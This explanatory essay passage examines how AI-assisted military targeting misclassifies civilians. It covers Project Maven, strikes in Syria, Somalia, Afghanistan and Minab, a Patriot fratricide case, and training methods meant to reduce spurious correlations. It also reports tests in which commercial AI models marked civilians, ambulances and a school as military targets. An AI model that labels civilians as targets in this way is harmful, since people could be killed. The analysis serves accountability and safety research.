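None of the figures includes a false-positive rate, the measure that matters most for civilians. Suppose an area contains 100 tanks and 10,000 civilian vehicles. A detector that finds 60 of the tanks could be described as "60 per cent accurate" regardless of how many civilian vehicles it mislabels. If it labels 1 per cent of them as tanks, it will raise 100 false alarms, and most of the "tanks" it reports will be civilian. At 0.1 per cent, it will raise ten false alarms among 70 reports.

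Maven's accuracy may have fallen in snow because it relied on a background shortcut, if its training images showed tanks mostly on bare or green ground. Snow also covers tanks, hides their tracks and blurs their outlines, which makes them harder for anyone to recognise. The published comparison gives a snow figure only for Maven, and one for soldiers would help to separate these explanations. If the soldiers' accuracy also halved, the images would be the main problem, and if it stayed near 84 per cent, the detector's training would be a likelier cause.

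Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Lowering the detection threshold to find more of them would also cause the system to mistake more civilian vehicles for targets. Aero Center leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

### The vehicle at Barisha

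In October 2019, American special forces carried out a night raid on the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance aircraft and sensors were watching the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation that draws on Manson's book, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

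The vehicle was carrying Barakat, a 35-year-old farm labourer, and two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that they had finished work at an olive press and were driving him home. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated the case but never released the results.

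The evidence for Maven's role is weaker than the evidence for the attack itself. Maven's role is known from Manson's reporting, so Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria*, an entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the evidence for it as "press reporting only".

Shabibi describes Maven as able to recognise "enemy personnel and vehicles", but the account of Barisha mentions only the detection of a vehicle. That detection was correct but didn't show who was inside, so someone had to infer this from other signs. The car was moving at night about 300 metres from the raid, as a car bringing fighters to rescue al-Baghdadi would have been. The commander had troops on the ground to protect and may have had more information. If the three men were civilians, the known facts suggest that a person misread signs that civilians and fighters share. Nobody has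 produced evidence that the software relied on a spurious correlation.

The software could still have affected whether the people in the car lived or died, because the observers might never have noticed the car without it. Suppose observers normally notice half the vehicles near a raid, and a commander treats every vehicle he knows about as a threat. A detector that found all of them would double the number of both hostile and civilian vehicles attacked. Better detection protects civilians only if someone also gets better at identifying the people inside the vehicles.

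### Somalia before and after Maven

The Barisha case concerns one car, but in November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept looked for a broader pattern in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived there in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The first three rows of the table come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the last is derived from the first two.

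| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase comes from there being more strikes. If the average number of civilians killed per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from the higher average per strike.

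The rise from one strike in seven to one in five could also easily have arisen by chance, even if the risk in each strike had stayed the same. The numbers are small, with about nine harmful strikes out of 64 before Maven and a little over 30 out of 153 afterwards.

Looser strike rules are the most obvious alternative explanation. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities. For most of the Obama years, American forces could target suspected members of the armed group al-Shabab only if they judged those people to be threats to the United States. The new directive let the US military's Africa Command (AFRICOM) kill anyone it deemed a member, with less coordination between agencies beforehand, according to The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia*. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and used private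 contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges these changes too.

Data from other countries also suggests that the rules for authorising strikes matter. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism examined 884 air operations in those countries and linked the civilian toll to these rules. The study used Airwars data, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official, explained that a target may be easier to find at home at night, when his family is there too.

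The rules changed nine months before Maven, so the "before" period contains about 15 months under the old rules and nine under the new ones. A fairer test would compare the strikes from March to December 2017 with those from the following months, since all of them took place under the looser rules but only the later ones could have involved Maven. This comparison would include fewer strikes, though, so chance would be an even bigger problem.

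Maven may have caused some of the extra strikes, because the Pentagon wanted it to find more targets and speed up attacks. In a causal graph, the new rules and Maven would each have an arrow to the number of strikes. Comparing only deaths per strike would remove the rules' influence on the number of strikes, but it would also hide any harm Maven did by making more strikes possible.

The death counts are also uncertain. An archived Airwars page, *US Forces in Somalia*, lists at least 91 civilian deaths since 2007 in incidents that the United States confirmed or for which Airwars rated the reporting as fair. The two periods in the comparison alone total 104 deaths, so they seem to include incidents with weaker evidence. According to the same page, the United States acknowledges five deaths.

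Counts also depend on who can investigate. The Nation reported that Amnesty International found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in five strikes but could examine only one part of the country. If monitors paid more attention as the campaign grew, they would have recorded a larger share of the later deaths.

One disputed strike took place on 6 December 2017, the month Maven arrived. Amnesty alleged that it killed five civilians, and an official called its conclusions incorrect, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. If the comparison includes those five deaths, moving them from the later period to the earlier one would lower the increase from a factor of 3.2 to 2.5, and moving them the other way would raise it to 4.2.

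The Intercept's version of the investigation, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reply to advocates who claim it did, such as the Palantir spokesperson who called Maven critical to "the protection of civilians". But it doesn't show that Maven caused the deaths. Under the looser rules, as many civilians or more might have died without it. Shabibi accepts that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes its role "nigh impossible" to establish.

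The Somali figures include no example of a false detection, so they can't show whether Maven relied on shortcuts. Unfamiliar scenery may have caused fewer mistakes in Somalia than elsewhere, because Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, which gives little reason to think that testing there was careful.

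### Emblems that the software may never have seen

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people, vehicles and buildings that the Geneva Conventions protect. In 2026, Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argued that these emblems, and the logos of relief organisations, "appear to be absent from training sets" for military models or count only as background noise. It added that the Pentagon has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, so its testing procedures don't check for the markings.

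The argument is plausible because so much battlefield data shows combat and lawful targets. But the article cites no dataset that anyone has searched for emblems, so their absence is only suspected.

If detectors do not learn to use the protective emblem, their other errors would be harder to correct. Relief workers often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use a lot of communications equipment and talk regularly to armed groups to arrange safe passage. A detector could learn all of these as signs of a military unit. The emblem is the only feature designed to distinguish a relief convoy from a military one, and although fighters sometimes misuse it, it is much better evidence than a vehicle type or a phone habit. Without it, a detector would have only the misleading features to rely on.

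Adding ordinary photographs of ambulances to the training data might not be enough. In an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, an emblem one metre wide takes up only about three by three pixels. On an infrared camera, paint at the same temperature as the door around it may hardly show. Builders would need examples from the sensors the system uses.

Tests of commercial AI models also suggest that exposure to such pictures doesn't guarantee correct identification. According to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, Vals, an independent evaluator in San Francisco, gave simulated military scenarios to models from eight companies. Many of the models marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as military targets, even though models trained on huge collections of web images have almost certainly processed many pictures of ambulances.

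Vals also tested models on satellite images of the school in Minab. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 22 of 32 tests, while OpenAI's models never did so in response to ordinary requests, according to *Inteligența artificială ar putea încurca civilii cu țintele militare*, from the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV. The school stands less than 100 yards from a naval installation, so a model may have used the surroundings to classify the building. Researchers could test this by removing the installation from the image and seeing whether the answer changes. The difference between the companies might also reflect how willing their models are to pick targets at all.

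Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude to rank targets, but Vals didn't test Maven, and Vals's results aren't evidence about the real strike. An Anthropic spokesperson said the evaluation measured image recognition, not the model's competence or involvement in any military operation. The spokesperson also said that the uses in the test broke the company's rules and that today's most advanced systems aren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons.

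### A snack bag at a school

A civilian case from October 2025 is much better documented than most of the military ones. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, software that searches security-camera video for guns raised an alert about a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of Doritos. Police arrived with guns drawn, handcuffed him, and searched him, but found no weapon.

Before this happened, the school district's security staff had reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal still reported the matter to the school's police officer, who called for support. Omnilert, which makes the software, said the process had worked as intended, because the software is supposed to pass possible threats to people for rapid checking.

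The student said he had been holding the bag with two hands and one finger out. A detector trained on pictures of people aiming pistols could have learned to use that hand position as a shortcut, or it could have confused the outline of a crumpled bag with that of a gun. As with Google's thermometer, someone could edit the hands and the bag separately to see which one changes the label. No such test is public, so a spurious correlation remains a suspicion.

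Guns are also so rare among the objects students carry that even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms. The officers in Baltimore County were able to search the student and find the bag, but a drone crew several kilometres away would have to decide from the picture.

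## Strike investigations in which people misread the same indicators

The police in Baltimore County learned what the student was holding as soon as they searched him. After an air strike, investigators can sometimes make a similar check by interviewing survivors, rewatching the recorded video and comparing each sign that alarmed the analysts with what was really happening. Nobody outside the armed forces can do this for the phones that SKYNET flagged or the people Lavender scored.

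There is no public evidence that a learned classifier caused any of the strikes on civilians described here. But the people who made the mistakes relied on indicators much like those used for signature strikes, and an army that trains a detector is likely to get many of its "hostile" labels from people like them. If nobody investigates who was in a vehicle, video of it can stay in the archive labeled "hostile".

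### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan soldiers on an operation in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, were expecting a Taliban attack because of intercepted messages. A Predator drone crew at an air base in Nevada saw three vehicles travelling together before dawn and followed them for more than three hours. American helicopters then fired on the vehicles, killing 15 or 16 civilians by the US military's count and 23 by the count of village elders.

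| What the crew saw | How they read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Three vehicles together before dawn | Fighters gathering for an attack | Travellers keeping together on a dangerous road |
| About 20 adult men | A fighting unit | Shopkeepers, students and other passengers, with women and children among them |
| Passengers getting out to pray | Preparation for battle | The dawn prayer |
| The vehicles turning away from the troops | An attempt to get round their flank | The rest of the journey |

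The dawn prayer was the clearest example of an indicator that could not help the crew tell fighters from civilians, because observant Muslims pray at dawn whether or not they are fighters. Travelling together was only slightly more informative, because civilians also have reason to travel in groups on a dangerous road.

The crew also had evidence that the vehicles were not hostile. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported at least one child. A member of the crew doubted it because he thought Afghans wouldn't have children out at that hour. He used the time of day, a weak sign that the vehicles were hostile, to dismiss a much stronger sign that they were not. Later messages called the children adolescents, and someone remarked that a boy of 12 or 13 with a weapon was just as dangerous as a man. The ground commander eventually heard that there were 21 men of fighting age and no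 women. The crew noticed the women only after the attack.

Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's inquiry, concluded that the ground commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. He blamed the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and command posts that failed to give the commander the evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. Poor communication therefore contributed to the strike, along with ambiguous signs.

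### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. US commanders expected another attack, and their intelligence suggested it would involve a white Toyota Corolla. On 29 August, drones followed a white Corolla for about eight hours before a missile destroyed it in the courtyard of a house.

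The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

| What the drones recorded | How analysts read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Toyota Corolla | The car in the intelligence reports | A very common car in Kabul, which Ahmadi drove for work |
| A stop near a suspected Islamic State safe house | Contact with the group | An errand to collect a laptop, by his colleagues' account |
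| Further stops, with passengers getting in and out | Preparations for an attack | Driving colleagues to work and home again |
| Men carefully loading heavy containers | Explosives | Water for his family |

Officials also took an apparent second explosion after the missile hit as proof that the car had carried a bomb. The military later thought a gas tank was a likely cause, and outside experts who examined the scene saw no sign of a second large explosion.

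Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the US Air Force, reviewed the strike. He found no violation of the law of war and attributed the mistake to execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting them. He also reported that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, though he thought a viewer could easily miss the child. The full review is classified, so outsiders can check his conclusions only against the footage and interviews that journalists gathered.

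Just Security compares the Kabul strike to one in southern Lebanon in November 2023, when an Israeli missile killed a grandmother and her three granddaughters after the family had loaded water jugs into a car. It suggests that in both cases an algorithm may have matched the loading to a pattern learned from car bombs. This is possible because early versions of Project Maven searched for such patterns. But Just Security acknowledges that outsiders can't know how the targets were selected, and the known facts in Kabul can be explained without an algorithm. Analysts who had been told to expect a car bomb would have had the same pattern in mind.

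### How a suspicion can grow without new evidence

Bayes' rule can separate the value of the Kabul indicators as evidence from any effect of confirmation bias on how analysts read them. In a hypothetical version of the case, 10,001 white Corollas are on the road in a city and exactly one contains a bomb. During the day, that car and 1 per cent of the others stop in a certain street. Stopping there is strong evidence, since it narrows 10,001 cars to 101. But if analysts pick one of the 101 to follow, the odds are still 100 to 1 that it's harmless.

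Analysts then watch that car for eight hours. The driver picks up a passenger, drops one off, carries a bag, loads containers and parks in a courtyard. If an innocent driver is as likely as a bomber to do each of these things, each observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds that the driver is a bomber.

An analyst who already suspects the driver may consider how well each action fits a bomber but not how well it fits everyone else. If he treats each action as three times as likely from a bomber as from anyone else, the five actions multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. He would then put the chance of a bomb at about 71 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent. Watching for longer would make him more certain, because he would see more ordinary behaviour to misinterpret.

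A program trained on few examples of families loading containers would also overestimate the ratio for that action. Unlike the analyst's estimate, the program's estimate of what one action means won't change with expectations about what will be found, unless its builders feed earlier scores back into it.

### The school in Minab

In Uruzgan and Kabul, people watched a target for hours and misunderstood what they saw. In Minab, a town in southern Iran, the target's location misled planners. Two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school there on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war.

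The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest account of the strike, drawing on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. Years earlier, US intelligence had identified the site as part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a branch of its armed forces. Later work on walls and entrances separated the school from the naval base next to it. Satellite images suggest that this work was complete by 2017, and show that by 2018 the school had brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

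Other accounts date the separation slightly differently. Amnesty International said the wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) says the grounds belonged to the base until 2015. All of these dates are at least nine years before the attack.

The planners treated the building's location as hostile because their database listed it as part of a Revolutionary Guard facility. The building actually stood on former military land. Changes that should have led the planners to correct the error were visible from above, and one analyst noticed them in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting.

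According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence it had not adequately verified, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is compatible with the account of an outdated database, because a report that a commander was in the building would have seemed much more believable to someone who thought the building was part of his base.

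### How a label can outlast a building's use

An entry in a target database typically gives a place, a category and the reasons for the category. Those reasons describe the site when an analyst looked at it, so if a wall later goes up or children start arriving each morning, the entry stays the same until somebody changes it. A building can also get its category from the area around it. If an analyst drew one outline around the whole compound, every building inside it would have been categorized as military, and the school could have kept that category after a wall cut it off.

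The building's location was good evidence for the original label while the building was inside the compound and the Guard was using it, so the label did not rest on a spurious correlation. The location stopped being good evidence when those conditions ended, much as the meaning of night driving changed at harvest time in the invented district.

Even an accurate target list becomes less accurate with time. Suppose an army has a list of 1,000 sites, all of them military when analysts add them, and 1 per cent of those still in military use pass into civilian use each year. After ten years without a review, about 96 of the sites, or 9.6 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰), will be civilian. A review every year would keep the number at about ten or fewer. The rate of change in Iran isn't public, but American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, so even a small share of outdated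 entries would have mattered.

A detector could learn these errors. If its developers used the database to label satellite images, a picture of a school with a painted football pitch would be labeled a military facility in both the training and test sets.

Some people may have known that the entries were old. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete Goons' Lethal Blunder Takes Another Dark Turn* relays a CNN report in which two sources said that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was badly out of date. The sources attributed this to "expediency". Their account doesn't establish that the entry for the school carried such a warning. If it did, the outdated label would have stayed in use because people chose to rely on it, and connecting the databases would have solved only part of the problem.

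### Human error or artificial intelligence

Military Times reported that on 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, to identify the school as a target.

Six days later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported a different explanation from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, who blamed the people who maintain target lists. The compound was probably a deliberate target, one that planners choose well in advance, and would have been on a list that US forces had built over decades. By this account, the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, rather than fixed sites it had already classified. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone company director, told Military Times that the strike was almost certainly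 on given coordinates, though he had no inside knowledge of it.

The Los Angeles Times account six months later makes it harder to separate the role of the people from that of the software. Staff entered the school site into Maven with its old classification, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Some personnel at Central Command, which ran the campaign, relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain this expectation.

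Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract terms.

Human-maintained data may have caused the original mistake, and trust in software may have helped it go uncorrected. Nobody has produced evidence that an image classifier examined the school and labelled it military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) points out that the reporting also does not establish that AI independently decided on the attack. A former CIA director quoted in NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) said he believed that a human had decided, with help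 from AI in targeting. His view is compatible with the officials' account, because a person can make the final decision after software has put the wrong building near the top of a list.

The officials also said that no one from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams had reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine, and it might have mapped the civilian surroundings. The officials didn't know whether it would have raised doubts about the school.

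### The official findings and the death toll

A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found in March that Central Command had struck the school by mistake, using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Later that month, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside the command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). The findings reached Central Command in April. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged a link between the explosion and an American strike when he testified to Congress in May.

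Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that by early July leaders had still not ordered a normal stage of the assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. A US official replied that the formal investigation replaced this stage and that the delay was due to failures that went back years. One of Cohen's sources disagreed, saying the military could have done both at once.

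In September, the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. It concluded that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. According to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also determined that the school was the intended point of impact, and cited survivors who said that missiles had struck it twice. If the school was the intended point of impact, the missiles hit the building they were aimed at rather than missing the base next door, and the mistake was in what the planners believed about the building.

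The mission did not have access to the Pentagon's files, and its evidence that the United States was responsible included press coverage of the preliminary American inquiry, so the two inquiries are not fully independent on that point. A State Department official said the United States gave the mission's findings no credibility. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reported on 27 November that the Pentagon had still not published its conclusions.

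The death tolls also differ. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) attributes the figure of 157 to unnamed independent investigators.

| Whose count | Total dead | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Local authorities, as reported by KBC | At least 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators, as reported by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| UN and Iranian officials, as reported by Military Times in March | At least 168 | More than 100 under the age of 12 |
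| Press reports in March, as summarised by The Week | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |

The two lowest counts are probably the best, because later reports break them down in more detail. ABC Color lists 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic, a total of 156. The number 168 may have started as a total and later become a count of children. NDTV quotes one Iranian statement about 168 dead children and another about 168 dead people.

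In March, the journalist Banafsheh Zand told Fox News that only Iranian government sources had confirmed the toll. She also asked why 65 boys would have been in a girls' school. She was right to ask for confirmation, but ABC Color's breakdown of the dead pupils, 73 boys and 47 girls, resolves her question about the boys.

### A rule written by engineers

A machine can mistake friendly forces for threats even if it has not learned from data. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) reports that the inquiry found faults in identification logic, procedures and equipment.

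The Patriot's computer tracks an object on radar and compares its flight with criteria that engineers wrote for each kind of threat. One kind is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so endangers the battery itself. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for this category were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq. The descending Tornado met the criteria, and the battery's crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired in self-defence.

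Broad criteria have the same effect as a low threshold. They were especially risky over Iraq because coalition aircraft flew constantly and Iraqi anti-radiation missiles were rare, if there were any, so nearly everything that met the criteria was likely to be friendly. The Tornado's transponder should have identified it as friendly, but the board thought the transponder had probably failed. The battery also lacked the communications that could have shown it more of the surrounding air traffic.

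Because engineers had written the rule down, the board could read it and identify the part that was too broad. A learned detector spreads its rule over millions of parameters, so an inquiry would have to run experiments, such as the background swap, to work out what the detector had relied on.

The criteria that the Patriot battery used in 2003 were part of the software, so other batteries could have used them too. Ten days after the Tornado was shot down, the Patriot system misclassified an American F/A-18 as a missile, and its operators shot down that aircraft as well. Small Wars Journal therefore overstates the contrast when it argues that the 2003 failure was confined to one battery, whereas an error in an AI model would now appear in every system that runs the model.

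### Could software have caught the mistakes?

The Minab strike is the strongest argument for checking targets with software. Albergotti points out that a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. It had a website, its name was on online maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. An analyst with a thousand targets to approve may not have time to look up each one, but a program could compare all the coordinates with a public map in minutes.

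According to Albergotti, human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the last day or two before the attack and sent any anomalies to image-analysis software, which can compare old and new pictures in detail. The software would therefore have examined a site only if a person had already noticed something odd. Running the comparison on every site would have removed the need for a person to notice something first, but it would also have flagged many military bases that had only put up a new building.

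After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but nobody can tell how much protection it provides without knowing how many targets it examined and how many errors it missed.

Software that looks up an address needs only an accurate map, but software that judges satellite images can repeat the planners' mistake. In tests by the evaluation company Vals, one leading model marked this same school as a military target in most of its attempts. People may also check less carefully because they believe a program has already checked, as some of Central Command's staff apparently did.

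There was no public listing to consult for the vehicles in Uruzgan and Kabul. Software that detects people in video might have detected the children in the Uruzgan convoy or the child in the Kabul courtyard, but it might also have missed them because they were small and partly hidden. In Uruzgan, a correct software alert would have reached a crew that had already dismissed a report of a child from the analysts in Florida.

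### The strikes that get investigated

The strikes in Uruzgan, Kabul and Minab drew attention because many civilians died and other people could prove it, so investigated strikes are not a random sample. The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff at first called the Kabul strike "righteous", and the military admitted its mistake only after journalists had traced Ahmadi's day. The military might still have him on record as a bomber if he had died alone on an empty road.

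Strikes investigated because of a public outcry can't provide an error rate for all strikes. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes and misidentifies the target in 100 of them. If it investigates 20 strikes that caused an outcry and finds a mistake in 15, the error rate among the investigated strikes is 75 per cent, while the true rate is 10 per cent. The other 85 mistakes remain undiscovered among the 980 strikes that nobody investigated.

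The sample also leaves out cases in which the same indicators correctly pointed to a threat. Some convoys that travel before dawn carry fighters, and a Corolla that stops at a safe house may contain a bomb. The three mistaken strikes prove that each indicator can have an innocent explanation, but they can't show how often each occurs among fighters and among civilians.

It is also hard to tell how much of the harm the indicators themselves caused. In Uruzgan, someone had reported a child before the helicopters fired. In Minab, an analyst had noticed the changes to the site almost seven years before the attack. Better indicators might not have saved the people who died in either place, because the correct information already existed, but the people who approved the strikes received a weakened version of it or none at all.

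## Which safeguards reduce the error

In the invented district, the detector raised about 3,000 false alarms, partly because far more civilians drove at night during the harvest than in its training data. The most direct remedy is to train the detector on more examples of civilians driving at night. Builders can also change the training procedure, program the detector to give no answer in some cases, or have a person check its flags.

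### Adding the missing civilians

Suppose the training set contains 5,000 civilian vehicles, 500 of them moving at night. In the harvest traffic, 30 per cent of civilian vehicles move at night, so the builder has to add about 1,430 civilian vehicles filmed at night to match that share. This makes night movement three times as common among hostile vehicles as among civilian ones, down from nine times. For a vehicle with no visible weapon, the combined likelihood ratio falls from 2.7 to 0.9, and the detector no longer flags it.

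The builder could get the same ratio without collecting new data by deleting about 3,330 of the 4,500 daytime civilian examples. But the detector would then learn from far fewer daytime vehicles, and the 500 night vehicles may all come from the same two roads.

Xiao and colleagues pasted objects onto random backgrounds, and their results are good evidence that breaking a correlation in the data makes a model rely on it less. They could check each object's label by looking at the image, but a military developer who adds night drivers to the data as civilian examples has to know that they really are civilians. The fact that no analyst has suspected them isn't enough. Bus companies and hospitals could supply vehicles of known status, though these may be easier to recognise as civilian than a farmer's pickup.

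A test of the new detector should use districts and seasons that are entirely absent from the training data. If the builder splits the video at random, frames of the same lorry on the same road end up in both the training and test sets. The test also needs many different civilian vehicles, and 3,000 frames of the same 30 lorries do not count as 3,000 vehicles. If a detector raises no false alarms on 3,000 separate civilian vehicles, the builder can be about 95 per cent confident that the false-positive rate in those conditions is below 0.1 per cent. That rate could still produce up to ten false alarms in a district with 10,000 civilian vehicles and 20 hostile ones.

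Such a test covers only recorded conditions. Blanchard and Bruun give the hypothetical example of a threat-detection tool that is trained on rural data and becomes inaccurate in a city. The population of a place can also change. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities make up around 16 per cent of a population in peacetime but can reach 30 per cent during a conflict. A detector that passed its test before the war might therefore have to classify many more people who don't respond to a shout or who move in ways that its examples don't include.

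Collecting better data can also harm the civilians it is supposed to protect. Bruun and Bo point out that fitting a dataset more closely to a particular place requires collecting more information about the people who live there, which can expand surveillance and infringe their privacy. The risk depends on the detector. A roadside count can establish that 30 per cent of traffic moves at night without recording anyone's name. A program that scores people from their phone records needs the records of many confirmed civilians, and an army that holds those records could later use them for targeting.

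### Training for the worst group

When the builder can't collect enough new examples, a different training objective can make better use of the ones available. Ordinary training minimises the average loss. If θ stands for the detector's parameters, L_g(θ) for its average loss on group g, and p_g for that group's share of the training data, the quantity to minimise is

L_avg(θ) = Σ p_g × L_g(θ).

A group here is a combination of a label and a suspect feature, such as "civilian, at night". A group with a tiny share contributes almost nothing to the sum. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average with the largest of the group losses, which Ye and colleagues call the worst-group loss:

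minimise over θ the value of max_g L_g(θ).

One training procedure gives each group of examples a weight and raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss, so the parameters change mainly in ways that help those groups.

A training set of 10,000 vehicles might include only 50 civilian vehicles at night. A detector that got all 50 wrong and made mistakes on 1 per cent of the rest would have an average error of 1.5 per cent. It would therefore be chosen on average error over a detector that got 4 per cent of every group wrong, but the second would be chosen on worst-group error, which is 4 per cent for it and 100 per cent for the first.

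The method works poorly when the network is large enough to fit every training example, as the standard Waterbirds network did. If the loss is almost zero on every example, the largest group loss is also almost zero, so training has little left to correct even though the network will fail on new examples from the small group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore also had to limit how closely the networks fit the training data, for instance by ending training early. Combining this with the method raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across two image tasks and a text task.

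In the invented district, the detector with a 4 per cent error in every group would flag about 400 civilian vehicles instead of about 3,060. Its precision would still be under 5 per cent, because only 20 of the 10,000 vehicles are hostile, and lowering the error in the worst group does not change that base rate.

The procedure also does not correct wrong labels. If analysts marked civilians as hostile for driving at night, those people belong to the group "hostile, at night", and the procedure trains the detector to flag them. Labelling errors are especially harmful in a small group. If ten of the 50 vehicles labelled "civilian, at night" really carried fighters, the procedure could put a heavy weight on teaching the detector to classify those ten as civilian.

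### Retraining only the last layer

A network's earlier layers turn an image into a list of features, and its last layer weighs those features to produce the scores. A network that relies on darkness may still have learned to detect gun barrels but given that feature too little weight. Deep feature reweighting keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small set of images with equal numbers from each group.

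If the data included 50 civilian vehicles at night, the balanced set would contain 50 vehicles from each of the four groups (hostile or civilian, by day or at night), or 200 in all. Darkness would be equally common among hostile and civilian vehicles, so it would no longer help predict the label. Retraining is fast because it adjusts only a small share of the parameters.

Retraining the last layer can only reweigh the features that earlier layers have learned. The networks that Shah and colleagues trained on artificial data used only the simplest feature. If a military network relied so heavily on darkness during training that it never learned to detect guns, a new last layer has no better feature to use. A retraining set of 200 vehicles is also small enough to contain new coincidences. For example, most of the 50 civilian vehicles seen at night might happen to be lorries.

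### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in the paper with the cows and camels, starts from data collected in several environments, such as different districts or seasons. It looks for features on which the same decision rule is the best possible one in every environment. If Φ is the part of the network that extracts features, w is the rule that turns them into scores, and R_e is the average loss in environment e, the problem is to

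minimise Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, such that w is the best rule for Φ in every environment e.

The symbol ∘ means that w acts on the output of Φ. Checking the condition exactly is very hard for a deep network, so the practical version adds a penalty that grows when a small change to w would reduce the loss in one of the environments.

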